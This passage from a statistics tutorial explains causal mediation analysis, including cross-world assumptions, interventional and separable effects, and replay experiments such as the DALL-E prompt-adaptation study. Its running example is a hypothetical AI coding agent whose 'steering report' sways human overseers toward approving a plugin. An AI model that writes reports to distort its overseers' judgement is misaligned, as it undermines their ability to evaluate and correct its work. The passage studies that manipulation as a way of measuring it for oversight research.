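Both decompositions go back to Robins and Greenland. In the terminology of *An Interventionist Approach to Mediation Analysis* (Robins, Richardson and Shpitser, 2021), the report-first order gives a "pure" direct effect and a "total" indirect effect, while the belief-first order gives a "pure" indirect effect and a "total" direct effect. The term "natural indirect effect" is less precise, because Pearl uses it for the quantity that equals 0.12 here and Miles uses it for the one that equals 0.18. Two teams could analyse the same experiment correctly and report different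 natural indirect effects, so researchers should state which report they held fixed.

The answers differ because the report and the belief interact, so the effect of one depends on the other. Believing the change is safe raises approval by 40 percentage points after the neutral report and by 60 after the steering report. The steering report increases the share of believers by 30 percentage points, so the indirect effect is 0.3 × 0.40 = 0.12 using the belief's effect after the neutral report, or 0.3 × 0.60 = 0.18 using its effect after the steering report.

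The approval rates above would arise in a population of overseers where the steering report never causes anyone to withhold approval and causes 36 in every 100 to approve, for the following reasons.

| Why the steering report wins approval | Overseers per 100 | Report first | Belief first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering is enough, whatever the overseer believes | 10 | Direct | Direct |
| Approval requires both steering and the belief, and the overseer would hold the belief anyway | 8 | Direct | Direct |
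| Approval requires both, and only the steering report produces the belief | 6 | Indirect | Direct |
| The belief is enough, and only the steering report produces it | 12 | Indirect | Indirect |

The decompositions differ only in how they treat the six overseers who need both the steering and the belief to approve, and who would have neither without the steering report. More data would not settle which of the two caused their approval, because both were necessary.

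Other mixtures of people could produce the same rates, including some in which the report deters a few overseers. But under the same assumptions, the four averages would still be 0.10, 0.08, 0.06 and 0.12. *Guide to Decomposition of Causal Effects Into Mediation, Interaction, and Direct Effects* recommends the epidemiologist Tyler VanderWeele's "4-way decomposition", which reports these four parts separately. That is the most informative choice here because it shows readers that 6 points depend on the order.

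If researchers can report only one figure, they should choose it based on the decision it will inform. Suppose a company can stop steering reports from changing what overseers believe, perhaps by showing them independent test results, but cannot change the reports' tone. By the report-first figure, approvals would fall by 18 points, from 62% to 44%. If the company can instead remove the steering language but overseers still end up with the same beliefs, the belief-first figures apply. Approvals would then fall by 24 points, to 38%, and the remaining 12 points of the total effect would be due to belief alone.

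*Interpretation and Identification of Causal Mediation* (Pearl, 2014) distinguishes how much of an effect is owed to the mediator from how much the mediator explains. In its invented example, a training programme raises the pass rate in an exam by 46 points and also leads students to do more homework. If the programme had not increased homework, 14 of those points would have been lost. The extra homework without the programme would have raised the pass rate by only 3.5 points. An official who saw only the 14-point figure might replace the programme with a homework campaign and get a smaller improvement than expected.

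Percentages can also mislead when the direct and indirect effects have opposite signs. If the steering report convinced many overseers but its tone annoyed others, the indirect effect might be +20 points and the direct effect −10. The total effect would be +10 points, and the "share mediated" would be 200%. Reporting the effects in points is better in such cases.

### The product of coefficients

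Before the work of Robins, Greenland and Pearl, researchers usually defined mediation through linear regression. Psychologists Reuben Baron and David Kenny published the most influential version in 1986. It rests on two equations, leaving out the constants:

M = αA + error

Y = βA + γM + error.

Here α is the effect of the report on the belief, γ is the effect of the belief on approval with the report held fixed, and β is the effect of the report on approval with the belief held fixed. The indirect effect is αγ, the direct effect is β, and the total effect is β + αγ. Researchers can also estimate the indirect effect by regressing Y on A alone, then on both A and M, and measuring how far the coefficient of A falls. VanderWeele (2016) describes this difference method, and Pearl (2014) notes that in linear regression the two methods always give the same estimate.

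To see how the product method relates to the natural effects, we can write the four approval rates as one equation:

E(Y | A, M) = 0.10 + 0.10A + 0.40M + 0.20AM.

The last term, the interaction, adds 20 percentage points to the approval rate when an overseer both reads the steering report and believes the change is safe. Without it, the belief would add 40 points after either report, and the steering report would add 10 points at either belief. Both controlled direct effects and both natural direct effects would then be 0.10, which is β, and both natural indirect effects would be 0.3 × 0.40 = 0.12, which is αγ. The product of coefficients therefore equals the natural indirect effect when the model is linear and the report and the belief do not interact.

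In the example, the report and the overseer's belief do interact. Suppose a researcher assigned half of the overseers to each report and fitted the two equations without an interaction term. With a very large sample, the researcher would get α = 0.30 and γ ≈ 0.49. The indirect effect would be about 0.15 and the direct effect about 0.21, so the researcher would estimate that 41% of the effect ran through belief. That figure lies between 33% and 50%, the shares given by the two orders of change, but matches neither.

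The estimated share would also depend on how the researcher divided the overseers between the reports. The fitted γ is a weighted average of 0.40, the effect of belief after the neutral report, and 0.60, its effect after the steering report, and a larger arm gets more weight. Even if the overseers behaved the same way, the estimated share would be 45% with three quarters of them in the steering arm and 37% with three quarters in the neutral arm.

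Worse, the analysis would hide that steering adds 30 points when overseers believe the change is safe and only 10 when they do not, which may be the most useful finding for oversight. A company that relied on the average direct effect of 21 points would underestimate how much steering affects overseers who believe the change is safe.

Randomising the report does not solve this problem. *A further critique of the analytic strategy of adjusting for covariates* (Kaufman, MacLehose and Kaufman, 2004) found that even without confounding, the traditional method of comparing effect estimates with and without adjustment for the mediator is unreliable when the treatment and the mediator interact. The remedy is to include the interaction term and calculate the effects from the mediation formula.

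### Drawing beliefs from a group

Some statisticians would rather avoid cross-world quantities altogether. Interventional effects do this by replacing each person's own mediator value with a random draw from a group's distribution. Let G(0) be a belief drawn at random from those that similar overseers would have after the neutral report, and G(1) a belief drawn from those they would have after the steering report. "Similar" means alike in the background variables that the study measured before the report. The interventional effects are

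direct: E[Y(1, G(0)) − Y(0, G(0))]

indirect: E[Y(1, G(1)) − Y(1, G(0))].

Under G(0) in the example, every overseer has a 40% chance of believing the change is safe, regardless of what they would have believed after reading the neutral report.

Interventional effects need weaker assumptions. Researchers can still estimate them when there is a treatment-induced confounder, a variable that the report changes and that affects both the belief and the instruction. One example could be whether the overseer opens the agent's log. *Inverse probability weighting-based mediation analysis for microbiome data* uses interventional effects for this reason in a study of leukaemia patients.

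If there is no such confounder, the formula for the interventional effects is the same as the mediation formula in the report-first order, so both effects would be 0.18. Vansteelandt and Daniel (2017), in *Interventional effects for mediation analysis with multiple mediators*, point out that a researcher who doubts the cross-world assumption can still interpret such estimates as interventional effects. Interpreted this way, the indirect effect means that approvals would fall by 18 points if a company could give overseers who read steering reports the same mix of beliefs as those who read neutral ones, assigning the beliefs at random among similar overseers.

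However, an interventional indirect effect may not describe anything that happened to anyone. Suppose that 50 of 100 overseers always ask for a review because company rules require it. The steering report convinces all 50 that the plugin is safe, and the neutral report convinces none of them. The other 50 overseers ignore the reports and run the plugin themselves. It works for 25 of them, who believe it is safe and approve it, and fails for the other 25, who do neither. Switching reports changes no one's instruction, so the total effect is zero.

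After the neutral report, 25% of all overseers believe the plugin is safe, and after the steering report, 75% do. If we draw each overseer's belief at random from these distributions, the expected number of approvals among the 50 who run the plugin themselves rises from 12.5 to 37.5. The interventional indirect effect is therefore 25 points, even though the report persuaded nobody to approve. The interventional effects also do not add up to the true total effect. *Non-agency interventions for causal mediation in the presence of intermediate confounding* (2022) lists both this and the false positive as limitations.

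If the researchers had recorded in advance who follows the rules and who runs the plugin, they could have removed the false effect by drawing beliefs within each group. They cannot do this if the report itself influences who runs the plugin. Miles proves that with a treatment-induced confounder, the interventional indirect effect can come arbitrarily close to 25 points in either direction even when no individual has an indirect effect.

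VanderWeele and Tchetgen Tchetgen, whom Miles quotes, argued that this would happen only in "extremely unusual settings", because it requires the people whose mediator responds to the treatment to be entirely different from those whose outcome responds to the mediator. Such complete separation seems unlikely among real overseers, but Miles also shows that the interventional indirect effect can have the wrong sign without it. The effect could be positive even if every overseer whose instruction changed through the belief became less likely to approve.

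## What has to be assumed about the overseer

The mediation formula computes a direct and an indirect effect from any two belief rates and four approval rates. These are causal effects only if certain assumptions hold about the people who supplied the data, and randomising the report guarantees only some of those assumptions.

### Why randomising the report is not enough

Suppose half of the overseers trust AI systems in general and the other half are wary of them. Suppose also that the overseer's belief about the plugin has no effect on the instruction, and that approval depends only on the report and on general trust.

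| Overseers | Believe it is safe: neutral report | Believe it is safe: steering report | Approve: neutral report | Approve: steering report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wary | 20% | 50% | 10% | 46% |
| Trusting | 60% | 90% | 42% | 78% |
| All | 40% | 70% | 26% | 62% |

The bottom row is the same as in the earlier example, so the total effect is still 36 points, and a randomised experiment will estimate it correctly. The true indirect effect is zero.

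A researcher who has not measured trust sees only the reports, beliefs and instructions. After the neutral report, 40 of every 100 overseers believe the change is safe, and 30 of those 40 are trusting. The approval rate among believers is 0.25 × 0.10 + 0.75 × 0.42 = 0.34. Only 20 of the 60 non-believers are trusting, so their rate is about 0.21. After the steering report, the rates are 0.67 for believers and 0.51 for non-believers. In both arms, believers approve more often only because more of them are trusting.

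Multiplying these gaps in approval by the 30-point rise in belief gives a belief-first indirect effect of 0.30 × 0.133 = 0.040 and a report-first one of 0.30 × 0.152 = 0.046. The researcher would wrongly conclude that 11–13% of the effect ran through belief. A larger sample would make the estimate more precise but would not correct the error.

Some researchers skip the formula and only check whether the treatment changed the mediator. Blackwell, Ma and Opacic (2024), in *Assumption Smuggling in Intermediate Outcome Tests of Causal Mechanisms*, reviewed 161 recent political science papers that tested a mechanism quantitatively. Roughly 40% relied on this check, while 10% used formal mediation analysis. Blackwell and colleagues prove that when only the treatment is random, the check can neither establish an indirect effect nor rule one out. In the example, the steering report raised belief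 by 30 points and approval by 36, but the belief had no effect on approval. Opposite effects on belief may also average to zero and still change instructions.

### The conditions one by one

Consistency links the potential outcomes to what the study records. An overseer who reads the steering report and believes the change is safe must give the instruction Y(1, 1). *Clarifying causal mediation analysis* (2020) points out that natural effects also need a cross-world form of consistency, in which Y(1, M(0)) must equal Y(1, m) if an overseer would hold belief m after the neutral report. A belief must therefore have the same effect on the instruction however the overseer arrived at it. This assumption could easily fail, because an overseer who decides the plugin is safe after weighing the evidence in the neutral report may be ready to act, while one who has merely picked up the agent's confidence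 may tick the same box on a questionnaire and still hesitate.

Overlap (also called positivity) requires every kind of overseer to have some chance of reading each report and of holding each belief afterwards. Suppose no expert believes the plugin is safe after reading the neutral report, because experts know that a test with a mock client proves little. The belief-first indirect effect depends on how often experts with that belief would approve after the neutral report, but there are no such experts to observe. Statistical software may still produce an estimate by extrapolating from novices.

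The output condition must also be unrelated to how overseers would respond. Random assignment ensures this, but excluding people who clicked past their report too quickly could undo it, because more hurried readers would be excluded from the steering condition if its report were longer.

The belief and the instruction must have no unmeasured common cause. General trust was one in the arithmetic above. Fatigue is another, because a tired overseer may accept the agent's account to avoid checking it and approve to avoid more work. Expertise may make overseers harder to convince and more likely to ask for revisions out of professional habit.

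Imai, Keele and Yamamoto (2010) discuss a close parallel in *Identification, Inference and Sensitivity Analysis for Causal Mediation Effects*. In an experiment published in 1997, 136 students watched one of two newscasts, which differed only in whether they presented a Ku Klux Klan rally as a matter of free speech or as a threat to public order. Students who saw the public-order version rated public order as more important and were, on average, somewhat less tolerant of the Klan's speeches and rallies. But conservative students may care more about public order and, in some instances, also sympathise more with groups like the Klan. This confounding would make concern for public order look less damaging to tolerance than it is, and so could hide an indirect effect.

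Finally, there must be no treatment-induced confounder. Suppose the steering report mentions that colleagues are waiting. If this makes overseers feel rushed, they may not look for faults, so that more of them believe the plugin is safe, and they may also approve it regardless of what they believe.

Measuring urgency does not solve this problem, as Andrews and Didelez (2020) explain in *Insights into the "cross-world" independence assumption of causal mediation analysis*. The quantity Y(1, M(0)) combines an instruction given under the urgency felt after the steering report with a belief formed under the urgency felt after the neutral one. A person who is easily hurried will probably feel more urgency than others after either report, so the two levels are related. The strength of that relationship cannot be estimated from the data, because each overseer reads only one report. Over a long session,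 earlier exchanges can create many more confounders of this kind.

One option is to assume that the report changes each person's instruction by the same amount whatever that person believes. This assumption would not hold in the original worked example, where the report and the belief interact.

### Two formal versions

Imai and colleagues combine most of these conditions in an assumption called sequential ignorability:

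{Y(a′, m), M(a)} ⊥ A | X

Y(a′, m) ⊥ M(a) | A = a, X

Here ⊥ means "is independent of", X stands for background variables measured before the report, and a and a′ can each be either report. The first line means that the report is as good as random among overseers with the same background. The second means that the belief is as good as random among overseers who have the same background and read the same report. With consistency and overlap, these two assumptions are enough to justify the mediation formula.

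Pearl's version starts from background variables that neither the report nor the belief affects. Among people who are alike in these variables, researchers must be able to estimate how often overseers would approve for each combination of report and belief, and how often they would hold each belief after each report. Pearl then requires that

Y(a, m) ⊥ M(a′) | X.

This is the cross-world assumption, and it must hold even when a and a′ are different reports. *Sharp sensitivity bounds for mediation under unmeasured mediator-outcome confounding* (2016) states Pearl's conditions as four independence statements. Two of them rule out confounding between report and instruction and between report and belief, and randomising the report guarantees both. The other two, the cross-world assumption and no confounding between belief and instruction, remain matters of judgement.

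Imai and colleagues show that the two versions are equivalent if the report is randomly assigned and the researcher wants the indirect effect in both orders. They find theirs easier to interpret because its second line "simply means" that the mediator is effectively random. That description makes the assumption sound weaker than it is. Because a and a′ can differ, the line also covers what people who read the neutral report would have said after reading the steering one. A researcher who looks only for ordinary common causes within each arm can therefore miss a violation.

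### The cross-world assumption

One experiment could, in principle, set overseers' beliefs and measure what they do after the steering report. Another could give overseers the neutral report and measure what they believe. *Graphical models for mediation analysis* (2018) describes the cross-world assumption as necessary to combine two such results into the average of Y(1, M(0)).

Robins and colleagues explain that no experiment on the report, the belief and the instruction can check that link, because none can observe Y(1, M(0)). Even randomising both the report and the belief would not help. The textbook *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) concludes that "no physical experiment can ensure" the assumption.

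The assumption can fail even when there is no treatment-induced confounder, though researchers often treat the absence of one as sufficient. Andrews and Didelez show this with an imaginary gene in patients who may have knee replacement surgery, where walking speed is the mediator and quality of life is the outcome. The gene damages natural knees, so it slows patients down only if they do not have surgery. It also worsens scarring, so it lowers quality of life only if they do. Within each group the gene affects only one of the two variables, so it does not confound them. But it makes a patient's speed without surgery related to the same patient's quality of life with surgery, which violates the assumption.

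Deference could play the same role among overseers. Suppose half of them are deferential by temperament, and the approval rates are those of the original worked example.

- The neutral report leaves room for doubt. After reading it, 60% of deferential overseers and 20% of the others believe the change is safe. It makes no request, so deference does not affect approval at a given belief.
- The steering report convinces 70% of both groups. It also presses for approval, and among those who believe the change is safe, 95% of deferential overseers and 65% of the others approve. Among those who do not, 20% of both groups approve.

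All the rates in the original tables stay the same, so the formula still gives 0.44 for the average of Y(1, M(0)). The true average is 0.47, because the people who would believe the neutral report are mostly those who yield to pressure. The report-first indirect effect is therefore 15 points, not the 18 that the formula gives. The belief-first figures are still correct, since they do not combine the two responses that deference affects. If the researchers had measured deference in advance, they could have avoided the error by applying the formula within each group.

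Andrews and Didelez simulated this kind of violation for 327,680 combinations of settings they considered plausible for knee surgery. With a yes-or-no outcome, the error in the direct effect never exceeded about 4 percentage points, though this could amount to almost 70% of a small effect. Extreme settings produced errors of 18 points.

Researchers can also drop the cross-world assumption, keep the others, and calculate the range of effects that is still possible. In the worked example, the average of Y(1, M(0)) could then be anywhere from 0.20 to 0.60. The report-first direct effect would lie between −6 and +34 points, and the indirect effect between 2 and 42 points. This range comes from a formula by Robins and Richardson, and it does not shrink as the sample grows. Much of the precision of the single 18-point answer therefore comes from an assumption that nobody can test.

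### Changing parts of the report instead

James Robins and Thomas Richardson proposed in 2010 that researchers ask about changing parts of the treatment instead of holding the mediator at a hypothetical value. In their example, the treatment is smoking, the mediator is high blood pressure, and the outcome is heart attacks. Suppose nicotine affects heart attacks only by raising blood pressure, and the other ingredients in cigarettes do not affect blood pressure. Someone who smoked nicotine-free cigarettes would then have a non-smoker's blood pressure and a smoker's exposure to everything else. This is the combination in Y(1, M(0)), and researchers could observe it in a future trial. Statisticians call the effects of these treatment components separable effects.

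A steering report might likewise consist of a safety claim ("OpenCode should start normally") and a request ("reply 'deploy' to finish"). For the request's effect to match the direct effect and the safety claim's effect to match the indirect effect, the request must not change what overseers believe, and the safety claim must affect approval only through belief. If there is also no hidden common cause of belief and approval, the mediation formula predicts how many overseers would approve if they saw only one part. In the worked example, 44% would approve after seeing only the request, and 38% after seeing only the safety claim. These are the two cross-world averages, which researchers can now measure by giving overseers each one-part report and counting the approvals.

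Such a trial could also reveal the error in the example where belief has no effect. The formula would predict 57% approval for a report with only the request. If the request itself raises approval, approval in the trial would be 62%, and the apparent indirect effect would disappear.

The approach depends on the parts of a report acting separately. An overseer may infer from a request to deploy that the agent considers the plugin ready, in which case the request also changes the overseer's beliefs. The trial would then still measure the effect of each part, but it would no longer separate the effect through belief from the rest. Nabi and Benkeser (2026), in *Formulating Cross-World Mediation Estimands Through Single-World Mixtures*, find such a split reasonable in some vaccine trials and more contentious for other treatments. Reports are easier to split into parts than most drugs, but deleting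 one sentence can change how people read the next.

Statisticians still disagree about whether natural effects are worth estimating when nobody can name the separate parts of the treatment. *Direct and Indirect Effects of Sequential Treatments* (2012) argues that a natural direct effect has empirical meaning only if researchers can explain how they would carry out the interventions in practice. Pearl defends natural effects because they answer real policy questions. For example, a company that plans to stop its drug from causing headaches wants to know whether the drug will still work when patients take only the aspirin they would have taken without it. Fixing everyone's aspirin at one dose would not answer that question. But Robins and colleagues observe that a similar example, about nicotine-free cigarettes, describes a change to the treatment and not an intervention on the mediator.

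The statistician Philip Dawid objects more generally that counterfactual analysis should be avoided because nobody can test counterfactuals directly. In *What Counterfactuals Can Be Tested*, Shpitser and Pearl (2012) reply that only such analysis can show which counterfactuals are testable and what further assumptions the others need. This is a good reason to study cross-world quantities, but it does not show that the cross-world assumption holds for any particular group of overseers.

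Nabi and Benkeser show that removing the cross-world element without splitting the treatment would require strong conditions. For the belief-first effects, some characteristic present before the report would have to determine exactly who would believe the steering report, and nobody without it could believe the change was safe after either report. M(1) would then be an ordinary background variable. Nabi and Benkeser do not claim that such characteristics exist in most settings, and no questionnaire is likely to predict an overseer's belief perfectly.

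When researchers can write a version of an AI report with one part removed, the interventionist approach is usually the better choice. When they can't, they should explain why no trait, such as deference, links the belief an overseer would form after one report to the instruction they would give after the other.

### Which background variables to measure

Before anyone reads a report, researchers should measure anything likely to affect both the belief and the instruction. For the plugin, this includes general trust in AI, experience with similar software, hours already worked that day, any deadline, and the tendency to comply with requests. They should also ask how safe the overseer expects the change to be and record the first instruction. Both may partly reflect traits that nobody thought to measure.

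In the example where belief has no effect on approval, measuring trust beforehand solves the problem completely. Among wary overseers, 10% approve after the neutral report and 46% after the steering report, whether or not they believe the change is safe. Among trusting overseers, the rates are 42% and 78%, regardless of belief. The formula therefore gives an indirect effect of zero in each group.

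Adjusting for trust can make the estimate worse if trust is measured after the report. Suppose that after reading the steering report, a quarter of the wary overseers describe themselves as trusting but still approve at the wary rate of 46%. Including them lowers the approval rate among self-described trusting overseers in the steering arm from 78% to about 72%. The rate in the neutral arm is 42%, so the apparent effect in this group is 30 points, while the effect among the remaining wary overseers is still 36. Averaging over the groups gives about 32 points. The adjustment has therefore biased even the estimate of the total effect, which a simple comparison of the two arms would have estimated correctly.

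The adjustment fails because the report changed who was in each group. Comparing the two reports only among overseers who believe the change is safe fails for the same reason. In the example, 75% of these overseers are trusting after the neutral report but only 64% are after the steering report, so the two groups are no longer similar. Adjusting for reading time, perceived urgency or whether the overseer opened the log carries the same risk. These variables may help explain what happened, but researchers should not adjust for them as if they were background variables.

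Adding more background variables also divides the overseers into smaller groups. Some groups may then contain nobody who believed the neutral report, or nobody who doubted the steering one, which violates overlap. It is therefore better to adjust for a short list of variables chosen in advance than for every variable available. The list will still leave out some common causes, but sensitivity analysis can show how strong these would have to be to change the conclusion.

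## Replaying human instructions through another system

The cross-world assumption is hard to avoid when the mediator is a belief, because researchers can't move a belief from one overseer's session to another. An instruction is usually text, so they can save it and give it to a second AI system. If that system alone produces the result, they can observe the cross-world quantity directly.

Let A now be the system a person works with, M the instruction the person writes, and Y the quality of the result. Y(1, M(0)) is the quality of the result that system 1 would produce from the instruction the person wrote while using system 0. Researchers sample this value through a procedure called replay. They randomly assign people to the two systems, collect the instructions from those who used system 0, and run those instructions on system 1.

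Replay also deals with common causes of the mediator and the outcome. A hard task leads people to write different instructions and also makes good results less likely, so comparing instructions with results in ordinary data would mix the effect of the instructions with the effect of the task's difficulty. A replay runs the same instruction for the same task through both systems, so only the system changes. Random assignment is still necessary, because otherwise the people who wrote for one system might differ from those who wrote for the other.

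### The prompt-adaptation experiment

In *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems*, Jahani, Manning and colleagues (2026) used replay to study why people get better pictures from better image generators. In December 2023 they recruited participants online and randomly assigned each to DALL-E 2, its successor DALL-E 3, or a version of DALL-E 3 in which the language model GPT-4 first rewrote every prompt (the participant's instruction). Participants did not know which model they had.

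Each participant saw one of 15 target images and had 25 minutes to write at least ten prompts that would reproduce it. Everyone who finished earned $4, and the 20% whose best image came closest to the target earned another $8. The models kept no memory of earlier prompts. After exclusions, the dataset contained 18,560 prompts from 1,893 participants.

Jahani and colleagues used a neural network called CLIP to convert each generated image and its target into lists of numbers. The score was the cosine similarity between the two lists, which is higher when the images are more alike. Because the same prompt can produce different images on different runs, they generated ten images per prompt and averaged the scores.

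Participants who used DALL-E 3 scored 0.0164 higher on average than those who used DALL-E 2 (95% interval 0.0104 to 0.0224), a modest gain of about 0.19 standard deviations. They also wrote prompts that were 24% longer, with about the same proportion of nouns and adjectives, so the extra words probably added description.

The researchers ran each group's prompts on both models to separate the two sources of the gain. The table shows the average score for each combination, relative to the DALL-E 2 group's prompts run on DALL-E 2.

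| Participants wrote the prompts for | Run on DALL-E 2 | Run on DALL-E 3 |
|---|---|---|
| DALL-E 2 | 0 | +0.0084 |
| DALL-E 3 | +0.0020 | +0.0164 |

Switching from DALL-E 2 to DALL-E 3 therefore raised the score by 0.0084 when the prompts stayed the same. On DALL-E 3, the prompts from the DALL-E 3 group scored a further 0.0079 higher than those from the DALL-E 2 group (p = 0.024). On DALL-E 2, they scored only 0.0020 higher (p = 0.56), which could easily be chance.

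### Two shares from the same experiment

Jahani, Manning and colleagues revised their paper in April 2025. In an earlier version, *As Generative Models Improve, People Adapt Their Prompts* (2024), they call the 0.0084 a direct effect and the 0.0079 an indirect effect. They point out that replay requires fewer assumptions than ordinary mediation analysis because researchers can observe the counterfactual outcomes.

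As in the worked example, the division depends on which change comes first.

| Order of change | Direct effect | Indirect effect | Share through prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model first, then prompts | 0.0084 | 0.0079 | 48% |
| Prompts first, then model | 0.0144 | 0.0020 | 12% |

Jahani and colleagues report the first share. The second is calculated from their figures (0.0020 divided by 0.0164). The shares differ because about 0.006 of the gain, more than a third, appeared only when DALL-E 3 drew images from prompts people had written for it. Extra detail in a prompt improves the image little if the model cannot render that detail.

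A company that upgrades to DALL-E 3 but keeps using its old prompts would miss about 48% of the gain, while one that stays with DALL-E 2 and copies the newer prompts would get about 12% of it.

Neither share is precise. A p-value of 0.024 implies a 95% interval of roughly 0.001 to 0.015 for the effect of prompts on DALL-E 3, or 6% to 90% of the total gain. The choice of score makes less difference. The model-first share was 45% with DreamSim, a similarity measure that follows human judgements more closely, and 56% with scores standardised for each target image and attempt.

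The direct effect also includes more than the image generator's contribution. OpenAI's service passed every DALL-E 3 prompt through GPT-4 by default. In the main DALL-E 3 group, the researchers added a hidden request to leave the prompt alone, but GPT-4 still changed 59% of prompts. Replay therefore held the participant's text constant, but not always the text that reached the image generator. In the group where GPT-4 rewrote prompts freely, the advantage over DALL-E 2 was 58% smaller than in the main group, so software between the person and the model can change the outcome considerably.

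### Were the first prompts alike?

Participants wrote their first prompt before seeing any image from their model, so these prompts, like the overseers' first instructions, should differ between groups only by chance. The first images from DALL-E 3 scored higher because it is a better model, so their scores are not evidence of an imbalance between the groups.

A proper check would compare the text of both groups' first prompts, or run those prompts on the same model. Jahani and colleagues report neither comparison. Their balance test shows that similar numbers of people received each combination of model and target image, not that those people wrote similar prompts.

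Prompt lengths, though, are what we would expect if the groups began alike and then adapted to different models. In the 2024 analysis, DALL-E 3 prompts were 6.6 words longer on average, and the gap grew by 1.17 words with each attempt. If the gap grew steadily over the ten attempts, it was only about 1.3 words on the first.

The missing comparison matters because the 0.0079 estimate is an average over all ten attempts, including the first, when nobody could have adapted yet. If the DALL-E 3 group happened to have better writers, their skill would count as adaptation. Dropout could also bias the estimate. The researchers excluded about 8% of the people they recruited, mostly for submitting too few valid prompts or not finishing the survey. If less patient writers quit because DALL-E 2 frustrated them, those who stayed would have written better prompts than the full group, and the estimate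 of adaptation would be too low.

### Longer prompts that changed little

In mid-2025, Jahani and colleagues repeated the experiment with a different task. The 1,857 participants in the final sample designed logos for imaginary organisations, such as a family brewery in Vermont that wanted a pine tree, hops and barley. They had no target image to match. A language model judged nearly 21 million pairs of logos, and the researchers converted its choices into a quality score.

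Participants again wrote prompts about 25% longer for DALL-E 3, but this time the extra length made little difference. The total gain was 0.81 on the new scale, or 0.57 standard deviations. The better model accounted for 93% of the gain with prompts held constant, and changes in the prompts accounted for the other 7% (p = 0.10). On DALL-E 2, prompts written for DALL-E 3 did no better than those written for DALL-E 2. The models changed people's instructions by a similar amount in both experiments, but the share of the gain that came through those changes fell from 48% to 7%. Measuring only how much the instructions changed would not have revealed this difference.

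Lin (2025), in *Learning to Prompt*, applied replay to the image generator Midjourney. Lin ran prompts written for version 3 on version 4 and vice versa, and attributes 73% of the change in the images to changed prompts, 20% to the new model and 7% to the combination of the two. But nobody randomly assigned users to versions, so the people who wrote for version 4 may have been different people, or the same people with new projects. Replay can show what each set of prompts produces on each version, but not whether the new version caused the prompts to change. Lin also measured how much the content of the images changed rather than their quality, so the 73% is not comparable with the 48%.

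### Adapting to a tool and being steered by it

None of these percentages estimates how strongly an AI system can steer its overseer. In the image task, the researchers set the goal and paid people to reach it. Participants learned from the images which descriptions worked and used that knowledge to get closer to the target. The images' influence on their instructions therefore gave them more control over the result.

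The plugin's overseer has to judge whether the work is good enough, and a steering report can distort that judgement. DALL-E made no claims about its own work, and participants did not have to decide whether to approve, correct or stop anything. A higher score also meant that participants did better at their own task, whereas a successful steering report could leave the overseer worse off. The 48% is therefore neither an estimate of steering nor an upper limit on it. Researchers who study oversight can still use the method.

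### When researchers can sample a cross-world outcome

In *Counterfactual Realizability*, Raghavan and Bareinboim (2025) explain more generally when such sampling is possible. They call a distribution of counterfactual outcomes realizable if some sequence of physical steps can draw random samples from it. Realizability differs from identifiability, which means researchers can calculate a quantity from other data using assumptions. *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (2026) notes that a causal model can define a counterfactual even if no available experiment can measure it.

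The paper's first example is an AI system that issues speeding tickets from camera footage. Auditors suspect that it penalises certain car colours. Colour might also affect the car's speed, for instance because other drivers react differently to a red car. To isolate the direct effect, the auditors edit the footage of a blue car so that it looks red but still moves as a blue car would. They can then observe the cross-world outcome in the natural direct effect, even where hidden common causes of speed and ticketing would invalidate the mediation formula.

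Raghavan and Bareinboim call this step counterfactual randomisation. Unlike an ordinary experiment, which changes a variable for everything that depends on it, counterfactual randomisation changes the value that one process receives while the others still receive the original. To do this, researchers must be able to separately alter something that carries all the relevant information to that process, such as the colour of the pixels in the footage.

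They also assume that each unit, such as a person or a car journey, can go through each causal process only once. From this they derive a test for the most favourable case, in which researchers can control every causal link separately. In that case, a counterfactual is realizable if and only if producing it never requires the same variable to arise under two different conditions in the same unit.

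Y(1, M(0)) passes the test when a person writes the instruction and a machine carries it out, because the person works only with system 0 and writes one instruction, and system 1 then produces one result. For the plugin, researchers could show the overseer the neutral report while leaving the steering report in the agent's own record of the session. They would then not need to replay the instruction later.

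When the mediator is the overseer's belief, the same person forms the belief and writes the instruction. In practice, researchers therefore cannot have the neutral report shape the belief while the steering report shapes the decision. They would need a report in which one part affects the belief and a separate part affects the decision directly.

A treatment-induced confounder causes a deeper problem. Suppose the steering report makes overseers hurry, and hurried overseers write different instructions and make mistakes when they install the plugin themselves. To produce Y(1, M(0)), the same overseer would have to write the instruction unhurried, as under the other report, and install the plugin in a hurry, as under the steering report. The outcome fails the test because it requires one person's level of hurry under both reports.

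Software can be run repeatedly on the same input, whereas a person can be tested only once. Jahani and colleagues could therefore run one saved prompt ten times on each of two models. Because chance varies from run to run, the results give an average for each model but don't show what both models would produce under identical chance conditions.

Raghavan and Bareinboim acknowledge that the test depends on a correct causal diagram. If researchers overlook a causal path from the report to the result, they may believe they have sampled a cross-world outcome when they have not.

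### What a replay requires

Suppose researchers want to know how much of the harm from the steering report comes through the overseer's instruction. The outcome is whether OpenCode hangs. The report can also cause harm directly, because a later agent reads it in the session record.

As before, 62% of overseers say "deploy" after the steering report and 26% after the neutral one. Suppose OpenCode hangs after half of the deployments, whichever report is on record. After any other instruction, it hangs in 10% of cases with the neutral report on record and in 20% with the steering report. Replaying every instruction with each report on record would then give these average rates of hanging:

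| Overseers wrote the instructions after | Neutral report on record | Steering report on record |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral report | 20.4% | 27.8% |
| Steering report | 34.8% | 38.6% |

The total effect is 18.2 percentage points. Changing the record first gives an indirect effect of 10.8 points (59% of the total), and changing the instructions first gives 14.4 points (79%). The instruction-first share is larger here because the record matters only when the overseer has asked for more work.

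These figures would be trustworthy only under four conditions.

Replaying an instruction requires a complete record of its context. The image models used only the current prompt, so the researchers had to save only that. A coding agent also depends on the files, the conversation so far and the results of its commands. The instruction must also make sense in the other context. An overseer who has read the neutral report might write "do that check first", meaning the check in OpenCode. The steering report mentions no such check, so the instruction would be unclear to an agent that had only that report in its context. Similarly, in the image task, many participants referred back to their first prompt on their second attempt, probably because they had not yet realized that the model would not retain it, and scores dipped in both groups.

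The AI system must also be the same version as in the original session. Jahani and colleagues ran their replays between March and June 2024, months after the experiment. They used fixed versions of the models and also regenerated the images for the original pairings, so that any change in the service since December would affect all four combinations. They still had to drop 305 prompts because they could not generate enough images from them without triggering the safety filters. A replay is less reliable if the filters reject more prompts from one group than from the other.

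A machine or people who play no other part in the experiment should score the outcome. For example, an automatic test can show whether OpenCode starts. But replay cannot measure the original overseer's satisfaction, because that overseer never saw the replayed result.

Finally, no human step may come between the instruction and the outcome. If the agent stops halfway to ask a question, the saved instruction contains no answer. The problem grows over several turns, because each later instruction would have depended on what the other system had just done.

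### Replaying the AI's output

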